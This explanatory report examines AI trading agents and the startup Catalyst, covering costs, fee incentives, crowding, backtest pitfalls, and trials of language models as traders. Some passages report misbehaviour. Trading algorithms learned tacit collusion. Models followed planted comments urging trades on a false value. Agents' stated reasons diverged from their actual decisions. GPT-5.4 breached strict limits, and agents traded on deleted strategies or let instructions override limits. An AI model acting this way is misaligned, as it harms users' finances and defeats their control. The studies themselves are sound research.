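Spreading money across assets is probably the easiest of these to deliver. Suppose a typical share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 40 percent, and the average correlation between shares is 0.25 (0 means that they move independently, and 1 that they move in lockstep). For *N* shares held in equal amounts, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is:

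variance = 40² × (0.25 + 0.75 ÷ *N*)

The return on one company's shares has a standard deviation of 40 percent. Holding shares in twenty companies lowers it to about 21 percent, but adding more never brings it below 20 percent, because the risk common to all shares doesn't cancel out. An agent that moved someone from one company's shares to twenty would nearly halve their risk without forecasting anything. But a cheap index fund does the same, so this is a reason to use some sensible product, not Catalyst's in particular.

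Robson pitched agents that would find the cheapest way to trade a user's thesis. That could plausibly save the user money, but to profit, the user still needs a thesis that is more accurate than the view already reflected in market prices.

### What ten days of trading costs

Small fees become large when people trade often and with leverage. Suppose someone with $10,000 uses fivefold leverage to hold a $50,000 position, which they open and close once a day. Each round trip costs them 0.1 percent of the position, or $50, in fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

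After ten days they have paid $500, or 5 percent of their account. They have bought $500,000 and sold $500,000, so their trading volume is $1 million. If they kept trading at the same size for a year, or about 250 trading days, the costs would come to $12,500, more than they started with.

To cover these costs, they need to be right noticeably more often than wrong. If each trade gains or loses 1 percent of the position before costs, they have to win 55 percent of the time to break even.

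About 300 such accounts would produce $300 million in volume, which would fit the "hundreds of millions" that Garfinkle reported for Catalyst's pilot. Between them the users would have put up only $3 million and paid $150,000 in costs. But 30,000 people who each put $10,000 into a share fund and left it there would also produce $300 million. At half the round-trip cost, since they have only bought, each would pay $5:

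| | 300 leveraged traders | 30,000 people who buy once |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | $300 million | $300 million |
| Customers' own money | $3 million | $300 million |
| Total trading costs | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost as a share of their money | 5% | 0.05% |

The pilot was probably closer to the first column, since it lasted a couple of weeks and focused on power traders. The volume figure gives a rough idea of how much business the pilot brought to whoever charges for trades, but it doesn't show whether anyone made a profit. It also can't show how much money people trusted the agents with unless we know the number of users, the size of their accounts and their leverage.

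### How brokers and trading firms earn

Many brokers charge no commission on share trades and instead earn money from trading firms, which pay them for sending customers' orders. This is called payment for order flow.

A market maker is a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at any moment. The gap between its buying and selling prices is called the spread. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the standard explanation for the spread, which comes from Glosten and Milgrom (1985). A market maker loses money to customers who know more than it does, so it has to earn enough from everyone else to cover those losses.

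Say a share is worth $20, and a market maker buys at $19.95 and sells at $20.05. One customer in ten knows that the price is about to move by 50 cents. The market maker loses 45 cents a share to that customer and gains 5 cents from each of the other nine, so it breaks even. If only one customer in fifty knows this, the market maker earns an average of 4 cents a share at the same prices. It can use some of this money to give customers slightly better prices and pay the broker for their orders, and keep the rest.

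Everyday investors' orders are attractive to trading firms because they rarely signal that the price is about to move. The Information reports that customers' trading produced most of Robinhood's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Trading firms may pay less for orders in heavily traded shares, because narrow spreads leave them less to earn.

Agents could make these orders more or less valuable. If they trade on news faster than people do, market makers will lose to them more often. In the example above, the 4 cents disappears once one agent in ten knows what's coming. But some agents may be easy to predict. If thousands of them buy a share whenever it falls 2 percent in a day, a trading firm can buy first and sell to them at a higher price. So a high payment for agents' orders would be a bad sign for the people who use them, because trading firms pay most for the orders they expect to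 profit from. As of July it was too early for the firms to judge, according to The Information.

Robinhood can gain even if each of these orders earns it less, as long as agents make customers trade more. Its executives have said that revenue per trade can fall when frequent traders make up more of the activity, and that the company cares more about attracting those traders than about revenue per trade. When customers connect an outside agent, they or the AI provider pay to run the model, not Robinhood. Catalyst supplies its own agents, so it presumably must cover that cost from what it charges.

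### What different fees would reward

Catalyst hasn't disclosed how it charges, but each of the usual methods would give it a different incentive to encourage trading. The figures below show what three hypothetical fees would bring in over a year from two people with $10,000 each. One buys a fund and holds it, while the other trades for ten days, as in the earlier example, and then stops.

| Fee | From the person who holds | From the person who trades |
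|---|---|---|
| 0.02% of trading volume | $2 | $200 |
| $20 a month | $240 | $240 |
| 0.25% of the account a year | $25 | About $25 |

A company that charges by volume earns a hundred times as much from the trader. Its staff will test versions of the product, and if they keep whichever brings in the most revenue, the agents will probably propose more trades, even if no one at the company has bad intentions. Payment for order flow has a similar effect.

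A company that charges a subscription doesn't earn more when users trade more, and heavy users cost it more in computing. But people cancel subscriptions they don't use, so the company still has a reason to make the product exciting. A flat fee also takes a larger share of small accounts. A $240 annual fee would take about 19 percent of a $1,250 account, which is near the low end of the average for Robinhood's agent users.

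Charging a share of assets fits long-term saving best, because the company earns more when the account grows. Robinhood already runs an automated investing service that charges this way, and it had attracted more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion by late April. But the company also gains when people keep money in the account that they would do better to use to pay off a credit card. It would also earn very little from the farmer, whose wealth is mostly in the field.

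Catalyst might instead take a share of profits, which could reward it for taking risks. If a trade is equally likely to gain or lose $1,000, and the company takes 20 percent of gains but bears none of the losses, it earns $100 on average while the user loses $100. Vest, the startup that Grigera Naón covered, also shares in profits, but it puts up its own money, so it would also bear losses from reckless trades.

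Two of Catalyst's investors, Jump and Coinbase, earn money when people trade. A trading firm like Jump can profit from taking the other side of people's orders, and Coinbase collects fees on its exchange. Either could benefit from a steady supply of orders from everyday investors, though no source reports that Catalyst sends them any, and both may simply expect Catalyst's shares to rise in value. Users could ask Catalyst where their orders go and who pays whom.

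### When many agents make the same trade

A correct trading idea can still lose money for some people when many act on it at once. Suppose a drought warning raises the fair price of a harvest contract to 40 cents. Sellers are offering 1,000 contracts at 30 cents, 1,000 at 35 cents and 1,000 at 45 cents. Thirty users each have an agent that buys 100 contracts as soon as the warning comes out. The ten users with the fastest agents gain 10 cents a contract, the next ten gain 5 cents, and the last ten lose 5 cents.

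Catalyst is too small to move the price of a large company's shares, but it could easily move prices in a thin market, such as a contract on one harvest. Selling can be worse because, if the agents all set their stop-loss at the same price, each sale pushes the price down for the next.

Using different models may not help much. As *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out, two funds with entirely different software can still make the same trades at the same time if they read the same news and pursue similar goals. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models recommended moderately diversified portfolios that varied too little from client to client. Letting the models search the web made the recommendations of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family even more uniform, apparently because the searches led them to the same current products.

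Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly language models trade. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. Then they removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained and compared the rest. More capable models were more alike, and coming from the same company made no significant difference.

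As with shares that move together, averaging over more models cancels out their separate quirks but not the ones they share. In this experiment, about half of the variance would remain however many models took part. The link with capability is less certain, because seven models make only 21 pairs and one unusual model affects six of them.

The researchers also put language models into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were language models. The researchers then gave every model eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error grew to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in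 the right direction only 42 percent of the time.

That is a harsh test, since real news is rarely unanimous and the comments included instructions to trade on the lower value. Still, neither result suggests that easy profits are likely for people whose agents make similar decisions. The agents either move the price quickly to its true value, which leaves little to gain, or they are wrong and lose money together.

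Some of this depends on the model. In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 produced severe price bubbles, while the newer Llama 3.3 of the same size kept prices almost exactly at fundamental value. A company could reduce crowding by spreading its users' orders over time or tailoring its advice more closely, though users might not notice whether it had. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) studies what happens when many clients' agents share one model and all sell together. It cites evidence that trading agents' stated reasons don't reliably match what drives their decisions. Two users could therefore read different, personal-sounding explanations for the same trade.

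### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Trading firms' algorithms could also make markets more expensive for everyone else. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few algorithms have information about an asset's value before anyone else does. If they compete, each trades heavily on this information, so the price moves quickly and their profits shrink. They would earn more if they all traded less, but each would then have an incentive to trade more than the others.

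The algorithms learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table of how well every possible trade had worked in each situation, defined by the last price and the asset's last and current values. After each round, it updated one entry with the profit it had just made. At first the algorithms often traded at random, but over time they increasingly chose whatever had worked best. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

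The algorithms nevertheless learned to hold back and earned more than competition would have allowed. When there was little random trading in the market, they could tell from the last price whether one of them had traded too heavily. If so, they all traded heavily for a while, which made it unprofitable to stop holding back. When there was a lot of random trading, the cause was closer to a mistake. An algorithm that happened to lose badly on a large trade gave such trades a very low rating and rarely tried them again, so it never learned that they were often profitable. The researchers call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) adds that the effect appeared at low and high levels of random trading but not in between.

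Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement. This is a fair objection to the word and may matter in court, but it matters less to the people trading with these algorithms. Whatever the behavior is called, prices were less accurate and the market was less liquid, so trades moved the price more.

The study provides little evidence about whether Catalyst's agents would collude. Those agents use language models rather than Q-learning, and in the simulation the extra profits shrank as the number of informed traders grew. Everyday investors also don't usually know an asset's value before everyone else. In the simulated market, they would more likely be among the uninformed traders, whose losses are the algorithms' profits.

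Goldstein also describes a follow-up with algorithms that could plan ahead. They learned to respond to a rise in an asset's value by pushing its price up too far and then selling to traders who buy whatever is going up. Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over to real markets fairly well, because being in a laboratory doesn't change how an algorithm behaves. That seems too confident, since real markets have many more participants, some of whom would notice the pattern and bet against it. But if the result carries over, an everyday investor whose agent follows trends would be one of the buyers the algorithms sell to.

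## Trials of AI models as traders, on past and live prices

Researchers have two ways to test whether AI models can outdo other traders. A backtest, which is quick and easy to repeat, runs a strategy on past prices as though it were trading at the time. A live trial lets the agent trade as new prices arrive, with real or pretend money. Researchers usually compare the results of either test with buy-and-hold, which means buying a set of assets at the start and holding them.

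### How a backtest can make a strategy look too good

A language model that seems to predict a stock price from 2022 may be remembering it from news in its training data. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested for this by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero with the number of questions Wang asked.

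Models don't necessarily use what they memorized in training. GPT-5.6 Luna forecast prices no better when Wang showed it the companies' real names than when Wang hid them. Agents given real names and dates earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but mainly because they held more stock. Still, anyone who reports a profitable backtest on old prices has to show that memorization didn't help, which is hard.

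A backtest can also use information from the future if it handles time carelessly. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule of buying a stock for a day after good earnings news and betting against it after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. can trigger a trade at the 4:00 p.m. closing price. Tested that way, the rule earned 0.32 percent per trade. When Wang used the minute of publication and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.07 percent per trade.

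The choice of stocks also affects the results. Wang's test covers 56 of today's largest American companies. Holding equal amounts of all 56 in 2020 would have returned 40.1 percent, compared with 17.2 percent for a fund tracking the S&P 500. Beating the index this way takes no skill, because a list of today's largest companies leaves out those that have shrunk since 2020. In a test with only a few stocks, one lucky pick can decide the result.

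Researchers can also fool themselves by trying several versions of an agent and reporting the best. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that the developers of FinMem, a well-known agent, chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test itself.

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of this kind. None fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of stocks, trading costs or the choice of settings. Eight of the ten studies with real prices and complete dates had no continuous test as long as a year. The reviewers chose the studies by hand and judged only what each one reported, so the review can't show how much any result was inflated. But it is a good reason to distrust high returns in papers about new trading agents. The reviewers cite a repeat test of an agent called TradingAgents in which trading costs roughly halved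 its return relative to its risk.

### Backtests of 2026 models

Wang's own backtest avoids most of these problems. Each agent started with $100,000 of pretend money, made decisions once a week, and could hold up to ten of the 56 stocks. It couldn't borrow or bet on falling prices, and it paid realistic costs. It saw each headline only after the minute of publication. Wang ran six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta through three very different periods, 91 runs in all. The table gives results from the runs that hid names and dates:

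| | 2026, to 11 November | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best model, on average | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| All 56 stocks, held equally | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

When the market fell in 2022, the agents had only 44 percent of their money in stocks. A portfolio that is half cash loses about half as much as the market, so the agents' much smaller losses that year don't necessarily show skill. Their caution hurt them in 2020. They had 69 percent in stocks when the market peaked in February, 14 percent when it hit bottom in March, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

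Wang emphasizes that the trend-following rule earned more than every agent in 2020 and 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because Wang tested five textbook rules and nobody could have known in advance which one to pick. One of the others lost 6.5 percent in 2026.

A better test of skill is to subtract what each agent earned from holding the market and popular types of stock, such as fast-growing companies. What remains is called alpha. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but this proves little because, with about a year of data, only an alpha of roughly 14 percent a year would have been statistically significant. The average alpha across all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1 percent, so the agents' choices probably lowered their returns or made no difference.

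Wang also compared each trade with versions that swapped the stock for a random one from the same industry on the same day. On average, the agents did better than 54 percent of these random versions, while an agent with no skill would be expected to beat 50 percent. The stocks the agents sold beat the market by 0.32 percent over the next five days.

News didn't measurably improve returns either. The agents that made frequent trades all preferred stocks with good news. But when Wang took the headlines away from two of the models, their returns fell by an average of only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Giving them headlines about the wrong companies also made no measurable difference.

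Robson's pitch for Catalyst is that its agents trade exactly when an event happens. In Wang's data, prices moved in the first hour after a headline, and an agent that traded an hour later or the next morning made no measurable profit. Trading within minutes showed no gain either, but Wang had only 58 days of detailed prices, too few to settle the question. The stocks were also among the most closely watched in the world, and news about a small company or an obscure contract may take longer to affect the price.

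Wang's six models were small or mid-size. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on a different task. Each model wrote a program to rank 3,042 Chinese stocks every day. The model could try up to five versions on prices from 2022 and 2023, then had to submit one, which the researchers ran on 2024 prices. The program bought its 75 highest-ranked stocks and paid trading costs.

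The researchers ran each model at different effort levels, which set how long it thought, for a total of 38 entries. Thirteen made money, but only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort beat the market, returning 18.4 percent against 17.1 percent. The paper concludes that no model beat the market, apparently because it judges each model by its highest-scoring entry, which for Sol was a different entry that earned 8.6 percent. One narrow win in 38 tries is weak evidence of skill. Thinking longer didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 29.4 percent at low effort, gained 4.4 percent at medium and lost 4 percent at maximum.

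GPT-6 Astra got the highest overall score, mostly by staying out of the market. Its program held cash unless most stocks had recently been rising. By 6 February the market had fallen about 30 percent and Astra had lost nothing. But it missed most of the rebound because it was in cash on three days out of four. It ended the year up 10.7 percent.

Many of the other models ranked stocks fairly well but still lost money. For six of the nine, the best-performing stocks were in the second or third tenth of the ranking, but the program bought only from the very top. The models also fitted their programs too closely to the practice years, 2022 and 2023. Revisions raised their scores by 10.4 points on those years but by only 5.7 points on 2024.

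The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because the market figure ignores trading costs and the agents' cash earned no interest. But these models were probably trained on text written after 2024, and any knowledge of that year could only have helped them.

### How long a trial must run

A live trial can't expose a model to future prices, because those prices don't exist yet. But separating skill from luck in a live trial takes a long time.

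The usual measure of a trader's skill is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe rate divided by how much returns vary. If a strategy earns an average of 8 percentage points a year more than a savings account, and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 sustained for years is very good.

A measured ratio can be far from the true one. Over a number of years, *T*, the average yearly return has a standard error of the standard deviation divided by √*T*. Dividing by the standard deviation again, to get the Sharpe ratio, leaves:

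standard error of the Sharpe ratio ≈ 1 ÷ √*T*

Fifty trading days are about a fifth of a year, so the ratio's standard error is about 2.2. A strategy with no skill could easily have a ratio of 2 or −2.

Trials that compare many models make this worse, because people notice the winner. Among 20 unskilled models whose results are independent, the best will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above zero. After 50 days, that is a Sharpe ratio of about 4:

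| Length of trial | Standard error | Best of 20 unskilled models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trading days | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 50 trading days | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Models often hold the same stocks, so their results aren't independent. This makes the winner stand out less, but all the models share the same good or bad luck in the market.

A strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs four years before its expected result is two standard errors above zero, a common standard for taking a result seriously. Even then, it would fail to meet that standard about half the time, because the measured ratio is as likely to be below 1 as above it. It would need nine years to meet the standard about five times in six.

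In Wang's data, the 95 percent interval for the Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide across 26 runs of about a year each, almost exactly what the formula gives. The same uncertainty is why profits from Catalyst's short pilot would have been weak evidence of trading skill.

No AI company keeps a model on sale unchanged for nine years, so nobody will ever test one live for long enough. A backtest can cover many years, but most of those years come before the model's training ended. Wang notes that FINSABER, a two-decade benchmark, has this problem.

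A live trial can't be repeated either. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that each result is specific to its dates, and that the same model can make very different trades from one run to the next, even with settings meant to remove randomness. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were just 8.7 points apart.

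### Live trials in 2026

The largest live record comes from DX Research Group, which runs trading agents for the public. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its products. The company reports bad results for its own agents, which makes the results more believable.

In February and March 2026, users put real money into 3,505 accounts, each run by an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3 model. For 21 days, the agents traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends mostly on their popularity. Only 16.2 percent of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its money. Together, users withdrew 92 percent of what they had deposited, so a minority of accounts, probably including some large ones, must have done much better than the median.

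The company had designed this as a contest, charging 2.3 percent on every trade and removing the weakest coin from time to time. An agent that bought and then sold with its whole account fifteen times would lose half its money to fees, even if prices never moved. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do with ordinary shares. The contest is more useful as an example of crowding, since 1,544 of the accounts bought the same coin within an hour on 1 March.

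The second product, from June to August, let users create agents to trade perpetual futures on an exchange called Hyperliquid. Most had $10,000 of pretend money and traded at live prices. The company compared them with people trading on the same exchange:

| | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trades that made money, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Trades betting on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |

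This comparison covers only a few days in August, and the people came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may have favored successful traders. But the agents also lost money over the longer period from 8 June to 26 July, $217,000 in total, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The simulated accounts were also easier than real ones, because every order went through at the current price and the agents never made the regular payments between traders that real perpetual futures involve.

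The agents typically used five times leverage whether prices were calm or volatile. In the most volatile conditions, the exchange's rules forced 4.3 percent of positions to close, compared with 0.7 percent in the calmest. Forced closures ended only 3.2 percent of all positions but caused 74 percent of the gross losses.

The company asked the agents to work out how far the price could move before they were wiped out, but this didn't solve the problem. Agents that did the calculation before a trade kept their positions the same size, and the exchange closed those positions by force more often. An automatic stop-loss and take-profit on each position improved results by 0.39 percentage points per trade, though the agents still lost money overall. If Catalyst offers leverage, it would be wise to lower it automatically when prices swing more.

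A better model might not have helped much. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real situations to three models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But when the researchers made the models choose a trade and asked three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its answer in 35 percent of situations, and two Qwen models changed theirs in 90 to 95 percent.

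In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller trial with five well-known models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. From 13 April to 13 May, the models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 American stocks with pretend money, making decisions every four hours. Among the accounts that could use a large set of tools, pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by return 21 times, while the ranking by how well they used those tools never changed. A month's returns are therefore a poor way to rank the models' skill, as the formula for the standard error also suggests.

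In one version of the trial, the models had to follow written trading rules, some of them strict limits. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gained about 5.7 percent, but GPT-5.4 followed the rules less closely. It scored 0.63 out of 1 on a combined measure of rule-following, against DeepSeek's 0.85, and passed the check on strict limits only 68 percent of the time.

### The 2025 trials

AI companies have since replaced the models in the trials of 2025, so the returns are now history. None of the three academic trials in the table counted trading costs, and all used pretend money:

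| Trial and market | Dates in 2025 | AI models' returns | Buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench: 20 American stocks | 3 March to 30 June | −2.8% to 2.5% | 0.4% |
| LiveTradeBench: 15 American stocks | 18 August to 24 October | 1.8% to 6.3% | Not listed |
| LiveTradeBench: 10 Polymarket questions | 18 August to 24 October | −57.6% to 20.5% | Not listed |
| Agent Market Arena: Tesla | August and September | −38.7% to 40.8% | 46.9% |
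| Agent Market Arena: BioMarin | August and September | −13.9% to 23.7% | −6.9% |
| Agent Market Arena: Bitcoin | August and September | −14.5% to 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Agent Market Arena: Ethereum | August and September | −13.1% to 39.7% | 18.6% |

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) backtested 13 models on prices from after their training. Each model started with $100,000 and traded 20 stocks from the Dow Jones index for 82 trading days. The paper's summary says that most models struggled to beat buy-and-hold, but in its results eight of the 13 beat it. The best, a version of Qwen3, returned 2.5 percent, while GPT-5 returned 0.3 percent.

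Changing the number of stocks or the trading period could reverse these results. Moonshot's Kimi K2 lost 4.6 percent when it could choose from five stocks, gained 3.2 percent with ten, and lost 0.5 percent with thirty. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ranked last from January to April, when the market fell, and first from May to August, when it rose. With differences this large, beating buy-and-hold by two percentage points over four months is very weak evidence of trading skill, especially when trading is free.

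*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) reports a live trial of 21 models over 50 trading days. The models divided their money among 15 stocks, and separately among ten questions on the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether the United States would have a recession in 2025. All 21 made money on stocks, 3.6 percent on average, but only four made money on Polymarket, where the average loss was 22 percent.

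The models' Sharpe ratios on stocks were almost unrelated to their Sharpe ratios on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best result on stocks, a gain of 6.3 percent, but lost 33.7 percent on Polymarket. Its Sharpe ratio on stocks was 2.6, well below the 4 that the best of 20 unskilled models would reach by luck. The Polymarket losses are also weaker evidence than they look, because all 21 models bet on the same ten questions and a few surprises could make most of them lose money at once.

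Yu and colleagues argue that the models' decisions weren't just guesses, because results got worse when the researchers delayed each decision by a few days. On Polymarket the delay cost about 2 percent. But on stocks a two-day delay improved returns very slightly, which suggests the timing of the models' stock trades had little value.

Agent Market Arena tested software designs as well as models. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) built four kinds of agent and ran each with five models, trading two stocks and two cryptocurrencies once a day. Their table doesn't support their conclusion that the agents can "consistently outperform" buy-and-hold, which did at least as well in 57 of the 80 combinations of agent, model and asset. Sixteen of the other 23 involved BioMarin, the only asset that fell, where an agent could beat buy-and-hold by holding less of the stock. On Tesla,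 every agent did worse than buy-and-hold.

The paper highlights an agent with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla, but simply holding Tesla over the same two months had a ratio of 6.00. Another agent, modeled on a hedge fund, had the same return to two decimal places with all five models on each of the four assets. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, but it seems more likely that the choice of model had no effect on the agent's trades, or that the results were recorded incorrectly.

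Alpha Arena, a contest run by the American AI lab Nof1, used real money. According to Barton and colleagues, six models traded with $10,000 each on Hyperliquid. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that the contest has run for two seasons, in which the models traded without human help and anyone could see their gains and losses. Because the trades were real, there is no doubt that the orders could be filled at those prices. But with only one account per model, the winner may have been lucky, and a contest like this can't show whether it would win again.

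### Where the trials agree and disagree

In both backtests and live trials, how much of its money an agent keeps invested explains more of its return than which assets it picks. No AI model in these trials reliably beat a simple alternative after costs, and more capable models didn't clearly trade better. In LiveTradeBench, models that ranked higher on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots by user preference, did no better on stocks and somewhat worse on Polymarket.

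These trials don't rule out an AI that can beat the market. A trading firm with a profitable model would have good reason to keep it secret, and the trials used general-purpose models with mostly public information. But an everyday investor's agent would start with similar models and information.

The trials had different results in falling markets. In Wang's backtest of 2022, all six models lost less than the market, while in StockBench every model did worse than buy-and-hold in early 2025. The speed of the decline may explain the difference. The market fell slowly in 2022, which rewarded anyone holding cash. In a sudden drop, like that of 2020, Wang's agents tended to sell near the bottom and buy back late.

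StockBench and Wang also seem to disagree about whether news helps. In StockBench, Kimi K2's return fell from 1.9 to 1.4 percent when the researchers removed the news, which they take as a sign that news helped. But Kimi K2's returns typically varied by 1.7 points between identical runs, so the half-point drop could easily be chance. Wang compared 18 pairs of runs and found no benefit, which is better evidence.

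### From the trials to Catalyst's users

In most of these trials, a model had to find profitable trades by itself, whereas Catalyst's users are supposed to bring the ideas. None measured how good those ideas would be, or how Catalyst's fees and any leverage would affect the results.

Whether agents follow instructions properly matters more for Catalyst, and the evidence on that is mixed. Wang found that one sentence telling an agent to keep at least 30 percent in cash when markets looked uncertain lowered its share in stocks by an average of 30 percentage points. The instruction worked in all six comparisons and reduced the agent's largest losses. But it was a single, simple rule, and GPT-5.4's frequent breaches in LiveMACE suggest that agents do worse when they have several rules to balance, though newer models may have improved.

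Barton and colleagues found stranger failures among agents that users had set up themselves. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. In the futures product, written instructions to trade frequently could override the setting meant to limit trading. Users need to see which instructions the agent is following, and any limit they set should hold regardless of what else they write.

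In the memecoin contest, owners who gave their agents concrete instructions with numbers were about four times as likely as the typical owner to make a profit. That may be a reason for Catalyst to push its users to be specific, but people who write precise instructions probably differ in other ways, such as experience, which could also explain the result.

Returns are also the wrong measure for some users. If the price of corn rose, an agent that had hedged the farmer's crop perfectly would finish near the bottom of any of these rankings, because they would include the loss on the hedge but not the gain on the crop.

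## What account records show about everyday investors

Catalyst's agents could help people without beating the market, as long as users end up better off than if they had traded by themselves. Brokers, exchanges and regulators hold records of millions of accounts, so economists know a good deal about how well people trade on their own and a little about what changes when software advises them.

### Households that trade shares

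*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) covers 66,465 American households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9 percent a year. The average household earned 16.4 percent, and the households that traded most earned 11.4 percent. Over six years, $10,000 would have grown to about $26,900 at the market's rate and $19,100 at the most active households' rate.

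Before trading costs, households that traded frequently earned about the same as those that traded infrequently, so the frequent traders weren't worse at choosing shares. After costs, the infrequent traders earned 18.5 percent a year, about 7 percentage points more than the frequent traders.

Trading shares cost much more in the 1990s than it does now, when many brokers charge no commission. The same habits would probably cost less today, at least for someone who trades ordinary shares without leverage. Barber and Odean think overconfidence can explain why people trade so much. Account records can't settle that, because they don't include people's reasons for trading.

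### Day traders in Brazil

Day traders buy and sell the same asset within a day. In *Day trading for a living?* (2020), the economists Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti studied everyone who began day trading Brazilian share-index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of almost 20,000 people, 1,551 continued for more than 300 days, according to The Motley Fool's *Tempted by day trading?* (2019). Of those who persisted, 97 percent lost money. Only 0.4 percent, or about six people, earned more than a Brazilian bank teller, who made $54 a day.

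The most successful trader averaged $310 a day, with a daily standard deviation of $2,560. After 300 days, that average has a standard error of about $148, so it is roughly two standard errors above zero. The luckiest of 1,551 traders with no skill would typically be more than three standard errors above zero, so even the top earner may just have been lucky.

The 97 percent loss figure leaves out everyone who quit early, so it doesn't apply to all day traders. The Motley Fool notes that the share of successful traders fell as the number of trading days rose, and concludes that people got worse with practice. A simpler explanation is that luck matters less over time. Suppose a trader loses a little on an average day, and the standard deviation of daily results is ten times that loss. The chance of being ahead is about 41 percent after five days, 38 percent after ten and 4 percent after 300.

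Catalyst's pilot lasted only a couple of weeks. Even if every participant had been a trader of this kind, more than a third of them could have finished with a profit.

A newer study, *As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil* (Chague and Giovannetti, 2025), includes people who quit. It covers 968,512 people who day traded futures in Brazil between the start of the pandemic in March 2020 and the end of 2023. Together they lost R$9.9 billion before fees and taxes, or about R$10,200 (roughly $2,000) each. As a group, they lost money on 96.4 percent of trading days.

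No occupation made a profit on average. Engineers lost R$12,500 each and hairdressers R$5,500. Doctors lost R$34,900, perhaps because they had more money to trade with. But with around 90,000 people trading on a typical day, the average loss was a little over R$100 (about $20), small enough for anyone to put down to bad luck.

These losses don't include trading costs, so lower costs wouldn't have prevented them. The money went mostly to financial institutions on the other side of the trades, which had faster systems and better information. Chague and Giovannetti warn that new technology could cause another wave of losses by making complex instruments easier to access, and Catalyst wants to offer much like that kind of access.

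### Options traders in India

India's market regulator, SEBI, has published one of the largest recent records, in Patankar and Rath's *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (2026). In the year to March 2026, 7.86 million individuals traded futures and options on Indian shares and indexes. Open's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* reports that 87.7 percent of them lost money. The whole group's net losses came to about ₹917 billion (around $10 billion), an average of ₹117,000 per trader.

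About 92 percent of the losses came from options, and nearly 97 percent of the traders mainly bought options rather than selling them, according to TaxGuru (2026). A buyer pays up front and loses the full amount if the market doesn't move far enough before the option expires. Contracts on their last day made up about 59 percent of turnover in index options. These contracts are cheap, so a trader can control a large position with a small sum, as with leverage.

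Some of the losing traders may have been hedging successfully. Someone who buys a put option to protect their shares loses the price of the option whenever the shares do well, and SEBI's figures would count that loss but not the gain on the shares. But an option that expires in a few hours is a poor way to protect long-term savings, so hedging probably explains little of the total losses.

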